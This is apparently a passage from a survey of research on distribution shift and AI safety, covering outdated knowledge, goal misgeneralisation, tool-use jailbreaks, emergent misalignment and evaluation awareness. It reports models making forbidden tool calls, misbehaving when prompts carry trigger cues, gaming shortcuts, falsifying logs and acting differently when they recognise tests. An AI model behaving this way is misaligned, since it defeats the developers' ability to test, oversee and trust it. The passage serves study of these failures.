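Lazaridou and colleagues also trained an out-of-date model that was 60% larger, with 448 million parameters. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than that of the smaller out-of-date model, but it fell behind at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data was better than the larger out-of-date model. The test compared only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards.

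*Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better* (Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer, 2025) tested models on older text instead, measuring how well they found descriptions of events in Early Modern Dutch archives. A model pre-trained on 6 gigabytes of text from the same period and domain as the archives, using one graphics processor, did considerably better than one pre-trained on 2.5 terabytes of other text using five hundred. However, these were small encoder models, which classify text rather than write replies, so the result is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

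In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared models on questions from a forecasting site, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a given day. They found that the accuracy of more powerful models fell faster after release. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 correctly answered 66% of questions settled before its release and 43% of questions from July and August 2024. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were 27% and 24%.

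GPT-4 had probably read the outcomes of many of the earlier questions, so its first score partly measures memory. That score could also fall much further than the score of a model that had never done well. GPT-4's faster decline therefore doesn't mean that it became more outdated, and it was still much more accurate on the new questions. Zhu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.50 between a model's size and how fast its predictions of Wikipedia text got worse, but about 98% of a sample of that text concerned historical matters. On BBC news, where 92% of the sample was recent, size had less influence.

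Zhu and colleagues use the release date as the boundary between past and future. The *knowledge cutoff*, after which a model has no training data, is more relevant but often hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with models' own answers and with estimates from testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated a cutoff of January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the tests detected boundaries at February 2023 and December 2024. A model's answer about its own cutoff may therefore be wrong by many months.

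Scores can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both did worse on later items at predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better on later questions about the news. The newest news questions came from 2020, years before the models' release, so this improvement probably reflects differences between the questions. Still, across 19 open models and 12 dated tests, predicting each year's score from the previous year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the average error by about a third.

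A larger model can be better at reasoning about a new fact without knowing it. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. Models asked to name 2019 office-holders from memory were substantially less accurate the earlier their pre-training data ended. When a model could read the relevant 2009 news article, its F1 score was 0.47 out of 1 whether its training data ran up to 2008 or 2009.

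*Test of Time* (2025) reports a similar contrast with more recent models and scientific papers. Performance did not drop after the cutoff on multi-step questions that a language model had written from the papers, but it usually dropped on filling in missing words from the same kind of source. The paper proposes that rewriting made the source unrecognisable, so having read it gave no advantage. A steady score on reasoning questions is therefore not evidence that a model's facts are current.

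### Search and updating

The usual way to keep an assistant current is *retrieval*, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The 2021 experiments showed why this can work. The older model's perplexity on the new words was about 695 the first time they appeared in an article. It fell to 76 when a word appeared again while its first occurrence was still in the model's input.

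*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on questions about German law, including 115 whose right answer depended on a change made after the models' cutoffs. Each model answered from memory, with web search, or with passages from a collection of statutes. In the last case, a program read the date from the question and excluded every version of the law not in force then. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks from another language model.

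| Model | Help given | Right conclusion | Right reasoning | Right version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | None | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Dated statutes | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated statutes | 87% | 51% | 70% |

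Many of the questions can be answered with yes or no, so the 40% that ChatGPT-5.1 scored from memory is no better than guessing. The models were instructed to decline if they lacked the information, but they mostly applied the old law with confidence. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined only 22 times.

Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT, and it can also make answers worse. Another set of questions covered events still governed by an earlier version of the law. ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion for 50% of these from memory, 47% with web search and 73% with dated statutes. With web search, models did considerably better on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that search tools favour recent pages even when an old version of the law applies.

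Retrieval from dated statutes requires that someone maintain the collection and that the question contain a date. Even then, about half the answers did not get full marks for reasoning. A language model wrote the questions, although legal experts checked them and rejected more than half. The experts also checked a sample of the grading, and their scores agreed closely with the grader's.

Another difficulty is that the model often has to decide when to search. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports a substantial gap between when models use tools and when people would expect them to, in tests that varied how much time had passed in a conversation. For example, a pharmacy's AI assistant might check whether a medicine is in stock, then rely on the same result when the customer returns a week later.

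Developers can also update the model. Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their older model on new articles as they appeared. This lowered its perplexity on new words from 110 to 66, but its overall perplexity on that news collection fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. On scientific abstracts, the updated model did better than the one whose original training data included the test period. On the news collections, the updates slowed the model's decline over time but did not stop it. They also made the model worse on older text.

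Luu and colleagues found that further pre-training on recent text helped much less than training on recent examples labelled with the right answers. Similarly, adding this year's web pages to pre-training may not make up for using last year's examples of what to refuse.

### Outdated advice and ageing classifiers

Prior and colleagues describe a study in which Vladika and colleagues tested eight large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence appeared. The models did much worse when the question required the current answer, and often gave the old one. Their training data contained far more older papers than newer ones, so a model can repeat outdated advice even when the correction came before its cutoff.

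The evidence on computer security is less direct. Thomas and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify the type of flaw behind a reported software vulnerability. Training on labelled reports from only the most recent year, rather than the same number sampled from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the next year's reports by 2.63 percentage points on average. The experiment shows that older labelled examples become somewhat less useful, but it did not test whether a model recommends software with a newly discovered flaw or a repair that no longer works.

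A safety classifier can become outdated when new slang disguises a familiar harmful request, or when a new kind of harm makes a previously harmless request dangerous. If the classifier misses a larger share of harmful requests in the new slang than of other harmful requests, its overall miss rate rises as the slang spreads, just as the rate of unsafe replies rose with group B's share of messages. A test set collected before the slang appeared would not show this rise.

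Tests of citation checkers are a partial analogy. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models could tell real scientific references from invented ones. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly marked real references as invented more often for papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were newer than the models' training data. The share of real references marked wrongly rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. A baseline checking tool, bibtex-updater, detected invented references about equally well at all dates.

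These numbers do not apply to safety classifiers, whose errors might go the other way. A citation checker may label a paper nonexistent if the paper is missing from its training data. A safety classifier may instead label a request harmless if its training data lacks the slang word for a drug used in the request. A developer could measure this in the same way as for dialects, by comparing results on harmful and harmless requests from each month with results on copies in which older words replace the slang. A new kind of harm needs a different check, in which people with current knowledge relabel the old requests, because these may still be labeled "harmless".

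## Experiments on whether safe behaviour carries over to new settings

A model can understand a request in a new setting and still handle it less safely than it would in a familiar one. Pre-training may cover situations that safety training never reached, such as the request in dialect described earlier. Developers therefore rely on safe behaviour to carry over from a much smaller set of examples, mostly chat messages, to every situation in which the model is competent. In recent experiments it often did, but sometimes a change as small as a tag at the start of the prompt prevented this.

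### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a system that keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition to any learning system. Under its definition, *goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there serves a different goal that had also led to good results in training. "Could" means that a better prompt or a little further training would be enough. "Goal" describes only what the behaviour achieves, so the definition doesn't require the model to want anything.

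One of their examples is an agent in a simulated landscape that earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes each time and which the agent has to discover. During training, a partner controlled by a simple program often walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it, since this earned the same points as visiting the spheres in the right order. The researchers then substituted a partner that took a wrong route. The agent followed this one too, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, and scored far lower than an agent moving at random. It could see its score throughout, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour.

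When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of ability did little harm, because a stuck agent scores about zero. The agent that competently followed the wrong partner kept losing points.

The same thing can happen in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example contained two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When the next expression was 6 + 2, which has no variables, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer.

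A more worrying possible case of goal misgeneralisation is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues speculate that its developers had trained it mostly on harmless questions, for which the most informative answer is also the right one. However, the people grading its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so training may have directly rewarded harmful answers. The failure would then come from a faulty training signal, not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

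### Training that selects a pattern of behaviour

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports an experiment in which training a model on one set of questions reduced its accuracy to zero on a second set that differed only in a formatting tag. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, the source of the earlier experiment with year labels, describes the method in detail.

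The researchers put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions. They wrote replies for two characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, while Bob does the opposite. Each reply begins with the character's name, so the name shows which pattern the model is following. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, learned to imitate an equal mixture of the two and answered 40% of the questions correctly under either tag.

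Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to questions with tag A only. Accuracy under tag A rose to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and accuracy under tag B fell to zero. Training on tag B instead had the opposite effect.

The mechanism is simple. Let w be the probability that the model replies as Alice, and p the accuracy of either character on the questions it answers. Then

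accuracy under A = w × p, and accuracy under B = (1 − w) × p.

Training on A rewards only w × p, and the easiest way to increase this product is to raise w towards 1, while the ability p can stay the same. If w starts at 0.5 and p is 0.6, raising w to 1 doubles accuracy under A from 30% to 60% and reduces accuracy under B from 30% to zero. In preliminary runs where the model sampled its answers, accuracy under tag A rose from 30% to 60%. The main experiment started at 40% because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, which seems to magnify small imbalances between the characters.

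Accuracy also fell to zero in models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two sets contained different kinds of questions. The researchers call their construction deliberately simple and say it may not closely resemble natural failures. They taught the model the refusals directly, marked the settings with explicit tags and had each character announce its name. They relaxed several of these conditions one at a time but found it hard to relax them all at once. Like the experiment with year labels, this one therefore shows only that such a failure is possible, even in a model that still has the necessary ability.

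In practice, the tag could be any feature that distinguishes training tasks from real ones. One such feature is the kind of task, since developers may train a model only on some kinds, perhaps because the others are hard to grade. In a larger version of the experiment with six tags, training on A, D and F raised accuracy under those tags to about 60% and reduced it to zero under B, C and E. Another possible feature is a clue to the date, such as the version number of a program that a user wants to fix.

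These gaps need different remedies. Developers can add missing kinds of task to training if they find a way to grade them, but they can't add next year's requests. The experiment with year labels showed that even regular updates may not carry good behaviour into the next year. More frequent updates would shorten the period that training doesn't cover, and removing dates from prompts might hide the cue.

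Failures can also be passive or active. In a *passive* failure, a model does badly because the input is unfamiliar or it has learned a coincidental pattern in its training data. In an *active* failure, something the model has learned makes it behave worse than it is able to, as when Gemma refused questions it could have answered. Neither term implies intention. Greater ability should reduce passive failures, but it could make active ones more likely if it helps a model distinguish training from use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is worrying for the same reason.

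### From chat to tools

In the experiments below, an *agent* is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to take actions such as looking up a record or sending a payment. Refusal training mostly concerns what a model writes, but an agent can do harm through a tool call regardless of what it writes.

*Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company, a school and a law firm. Most requests were *jailbreaks*, worded to get around safety training. An interaction counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of interactions and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Adding safety instructions raised these figures to 95% for Claude and to 38% to 73% for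 the others.

The experiment also recorded whether a model's final message refused the request. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 interactions but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude with safety instructions did so in 1% of its refusals. Because the final message comes after the tool calls, the model may in some of these cases have refused only after looking at the data.

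Claude's lead came largely from not calling tools, which was the case in 74% of its interactions under the neutral prompt. Among interactions with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoided tools rather than making better decisions about them. But making no call is also the right response to a forbidden request, so avoiding tools would count against Claude only if it did so on legitimate requests too.

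In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured transfer more directly by giving five open models 384 harmful requests about finance, health care, education and law, each in a chat version and a version with tools. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat | Unsafe tool call after not refusing in chat |
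|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

When given tools, the models made no unsafe call on 48% to 90% of the requests they had refused in chat. Llama and Gemma were about half as likely to make an unsafe call if they had refused the request in chat, but for Qwen the risk was high either way. Command R's rates of unsafe calls were low partly because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named the tools to be used, so these rates include the effect of different wording.

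Safety instructions helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral system prompt, they cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers also averaged each model's internal activity on harmful chat requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference as its "refusal direction". In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, so the weaker refusal signal explains part of the failure. But this worked mostly by making the models call no tool at all, rather than choose safer actions.

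*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger contrast, with violations rising from 0% in chat to as much as 85% with tools. But the 0% is a weak baseline because the paper counts "operational" violations, which a model without tools cannot commit.

### Longer tasks and conversations

Tool results also make the model's input longer. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that process both images and text on three safety benchmarks, and finds that they refuse harmful requests less often when they use tools. The paper attributes this partly to the original request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. A harmful request could also become less prominent in a long conversation, but these experiments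 did not test that.

Longer tasks can also create situations that rarely arise in short ones. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and a monster was nearly always nearby, so collecting shields was sensible. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields instead of apples.

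An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, because its training had included periods without monsters. This suggests that a chat model's training conversations don't have to be as long as the longest one it will have in use, provided they include the situations that only long conversations produce. In the pharmacy example, such a situation might be a customer mentioning a child's age forty messages before asking about a dose. The developer could test this by asking the same question right after mentioning the age and again after forty unrelated messages.

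### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

Safety training sometimes spreads less than developers hope, but training on a narrow kind of bad example can cause broad misbehaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

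Adding good examples to the training data appeared to solve the problem when models were tested on a standard set of questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code examples. When trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. Models trained first on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples also passed the standard questions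 but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from code.

The good behaviour had carried over to ordinary questions, so the standard test was accurate for those. But it would have been misleading for a service whose users sent other kinds of requests. If one request in ten had the Python format, GPT-4o's overall rate of misaligned answers would be at least 2.2%, more than five times the 0.4% ceiling in the standard test.

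The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

These experiments are artificial, but the insecure-code mixture is closer to ordinary training than the Alice and Bob experiment. The researchers supplied the bad code but gave the model no examples of the broader misbehaviour and no rule connecting it to Python. A developer could create similar conditions by accident if a few bad examples got into a large collection of good ones.

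Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example by saying that cheating on a coding task is allowed. This also prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the instruction brought it back, sometimes even when they meant the opposite. Such prompts had a weaker effect when the model had trained on its own outputs or on examples that included written-out reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues still think such remedies may be worth using because they reduce misbehaviour overall, provided that developers don't treat a clean result on a standard test as proof that it is gone.

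### Learning caution when uncertain

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures are failures under distribution shift. Developers presumably would not have released a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. He counts jailbreaks as a shift that users create deliberately. He also treats a model that behaves well only when supervised as failing under a shift, from supervised to unsupervised use.

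Plaut grants several exceptions. Some faults were already present in training, where developers missed them because they were rare, or noticed them and accepted the risk. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives one harmful reply in every 10,000 messages, both in testing and in use. A test of 2,000 messages would then have an 82% chance of finding no harmful reply, even without any distribution shift. Plaut also excludes most privacy problems, as well as harm from interactions between systems that would each be safe alone. If graders rewarded InstructGPT for harmful answers, its advice on shoplifting would be an exception too.

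Plaut doubts that broader training alone can prevent the failures that do come from a shift. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is in the way, nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training would solve the problem for vases but not for the next unfamiliar object, and people cannot check every action of every system. He therefore proposes, much as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016, that systems learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action such as doing nothing.

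A prompt alone can produce some of this caution. Plaut and his collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well.

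Detecting when a system is about to pursue the wrong goal is harder. In CoinRun, a video game that Langosco and colleagues used earlier, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the wall. Plaut's group let the agent hand control to a mentor when it seemed uncertain. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help on randomly chosen levels.

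One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent gave a low probability to its preferred action. The other had a small chance of asking at every step, so the longer an agent played without finding the coin, the more likely it was to get help. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

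Language models carry some usable information about their uncertainty. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gave to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, and did so better in more capable models. In chat models, however, this probability did not match the frequency of right answers, so a developer could not read 90% as a one-in-ten chance of error. Multiple-choice questions are also much simpler than the tasks agents carry out. Plaut calls for systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models and says that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated it only in video games. Gopher's needless question is a small counterexample.

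A model's caution is learned, so it may also fail to carry over to new settings. An assistant that has learned to consult a pharmacist before answering a difficult question in chat might not do so before placing an order through a tool. Its developer would have to test orders separately and include many routine ones to measure how often the assistant interrupts the pharmacist unnecessarily.

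## Safety tests before release and what they missed

Each of the four failures needs a different kind of test, and a test for temporal shift can only use past data. A model that passes its tests can still fail in rare cases, especially for groups that supplied few of the test messages. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in each. OpenAI has published accounts of three failures that its tests missed, and distribution shift explains some of them much better than others.

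### A test for each failure

The training loss reveals underfitting. If a larger model or a longer training run reaches a much lower loss on the same examples, the original model had not learned all it could from them. A held-out test reveals overfitting, as long as developers don't use it too often. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model on the same held-out examples and keeps the best one has begun to fit the model to those examples. Held-out scores can also overstate the ability of a model that has trained on the test task.

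To detect population shift, a developer needs samples from the missing group. The pharmacy would have to collect real messages from Polish parents, not translations of its English test messages, and have someone who reads Polish grade the replies.

Nobody can collect next year's messages, so the only test for temporal shift is a *backtest*, which treats a past date as the present. The pharmacy could take an assistant whose training ended in January 2025, give it customers' messages from each later month of that year, and grade the replies by the medical advice in force at the time. This would give an error rate for each month after training. The experiments that tested old models on newer articles were backtests.

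A backtest needs a model trained before the period it is tested on. An assistant trained in 2026 was probably trained on text about the changes of 2025, so testing it on messages from 2025 partly measures its recall of those changes. The pharmacy therefore has to test an older assistant and assume that later changes will affect the new one in the same way. It must also leave out any later repairs, such as a filter added in June because of a failure in May. A backtest also includes only changes that happened. If no regulator lowered a dose in 2025, the backtest doesn't test how the assistant handles a lowered dose.

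### What a clean result certifies

Suppose the pharmacy tests its assistant on 3,000 messages and finds no unsafe reply. If the true rate of unsafe replies is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^3000.

The chance of the test finding no unsafe replies falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the pharmacy can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. This matches the earlier limit of 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At a million messages a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly a thousand unsafe replies daily.

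The limit is much higher for a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 messages came from group B, its rate could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

This is compatible with the overall limit, because a group that sends 1% of messages and gets an unsafe reply to 9.5% of them adds only 0.095 percentage points to the overall rate. If group B's share of messages then grows to 20%, the overall rate could reach 1.9% even if group A never got an unsafe reply.

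Lowering group B's limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean results from that group. A random sample of all messages would have to contain 300,000 to include that many from group B, so sampling the group deliberately would require testing far fewer messages.

The calculation assumes that the test messages are independent and that the grader catches every unsafe reply. If the 3,000 messages are 30 variations on each of 100 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent messages, which would give a limit of 3%. If the grader misses half of all unsafe replies, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

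Testing alone is not a practical way to show that the risk of a very rare disaster is acceptably low. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk for a lorry driving on a motorway. By the same rule, showing that a lorry meets this standard would take 300 million hours of driving without a death, or more than 34,000 years of continuous driving by one lorry.

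### Shifted test sets

A *shifted test set* is designed to differ from the training data, for example in dialect, length of conversation or access to tools. It can reveal failures that a held-out test cannot, and if it changes only one feature at a time, it also shows which feature causes them. The tool versions of chat requests in the previous section tested refusals this way.

The number of tests grows quickly when they have to cover every combination of conditions. Ten languages, twenty subjects, five conversation lengths, and versions with and without tools make 2,000 kinds of input. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% for each kind would take about 300 tests without a failure, or 600,000 in all, and the tests would still miss slang that customers start using next year. Success on many past shifts is good evidence about a new one only if the new one resembles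 them, and testers can only assume that it will.

Engineers in other fields reduce this problem by limiting where people may use a system. Dietterich describes how they define an "operational design domain", divide it into scenarios and assess the hazards of each one. He proposes deliberately collecting training data for every scenario, since the usual practice of gathering whatever data are available can miss some. But he notes that general-purpose AI has no defined domain except in narrow applications. For example, a pharmacy could list the questions its assistant may answer and refer the rest to a pharmacist, but the developer of a general chatbot has no such list.

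### A classifier that did well in validation

A 2026 competition shows how badly a test on familiar data can mislead. PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis, gave teams a user's request and an AI system's written reasoning, and asked them to label the reasoning safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one team's attempts.

The reasoning in the training data averaged 40 to 56 steps and was all in one language, while the reasoning in the final test averaged five steps and came in more than fifteen languages. Condrey compared his methods on validation data, held-out examples that a developer uses to choose between models. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

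| Method | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Harmful request and no refusal | not applicable | 0.640 |
| Several signals combined | not applicable | 0.660 |

Ordinary validation favoured XLM-RoBERTa because the validation examples shared the training data's length and language. A pattern that worked only on long texts in that language was useless on the final test, but it raised the validation score just as much as a pattern that would work anywhere.

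Condrey illustrates this with a related task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones. All the training examples were mathematics, while 84% of the test was on other subjects. One useful feature was the heading "Final Answer:", which appeared in 93.6% of the training samples and none of the test samples. He did not publish a similar breakdown for XLM-RoBERTa, so his explanation of its failure is an inference, developed after he saw the results.

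Condrey's table shows two methods with worse test scores than the model that had the best validation score, although his text says that model did worst on the test. The two methods with the best validation scores also had the best test scores among the first four methods, but in the opposite order. Validation therefore helped somewhat in ranking the methods, but it greatly overstated how well any of them would work.

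The method in the fifth row asked Claude Sonnet whether the request was harmful, then searched the reasoning for refusals in 22 languages. It labelled a case unsafe only if Claude judged the request harmful and the search found no refusal. Both checks apply to text of any length. The combined method built on this one and placed third in a field of seven teams, where the winner scored 0.75. A team that knew the new texts would be short and multilingual could also have shortened and translated part of its validation data before choosing a model.

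### When the model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in each, as Gemma did with tags A and B. An exam-style question or an implausible file name may be enough for a model to recognize a test.

Let a be the share of interactions that the model treats as tests, with a_test for real tests and a_use for real use. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it treats an interaction as a test, and f₀ its failure rate otherwise. If the tasks are the same in other respects,

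failure rate in tests − failure rate in use = (a_test − a_use) × (f₁ − f₀).

Suppose a model treats 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests. It fails in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 3% of the others. Its failure rate is then 1.02% in tests and 2.9% in use. If it failed at the same rate in both kinds of case, the tests would accurately measure its failure rate in use, however easily it recognised them.

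The first factor is often large. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it which were tests. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for mentions of tests, grading or oversight. The table includes simulated use, which the next part describes.

| Kind of interaction | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
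|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly working against what developers want, and reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The first column measures what the model can recognise when asked, which is far more than it mentions unprompted. Many of the wrong classifications in real use involved people informally testing the model or wanting help with school assignments.

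Other models can also tell tests from real conversations, to varying degrees. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), four open models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can tell the two apart from the internal activity of six open models. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

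Developers can create this awareness without meaning to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. This stage included no alignment tasks, yet the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests that the researchers ran with Apollo Research's scenarios. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The rate of misaligned actions hardly changed in several scenarios, so the growing awareness did not consistently make the model look safer.

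Later safety training made the model's written reasoning about grading or oversight rarer in some scenarios. In one where the model could falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for its own sake or had only stopped writing this reasoning down.

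Newer models show still more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system cards, in which an automated audit found that the model's belief that it was being tested influenced a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Because the audit used tools that read a model's internal activity, these figures cannot be compared with the 20.6% for o3, which counts only what the model wrote. Anthropic had already noted in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model doesn't always say when it is aware of being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

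### How awareness changes behaviour

Cheema objects that the 43% doesn't show the direction or size of the effect, and the evidence on both is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

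OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real programming work. All six did worse in the test than in the real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

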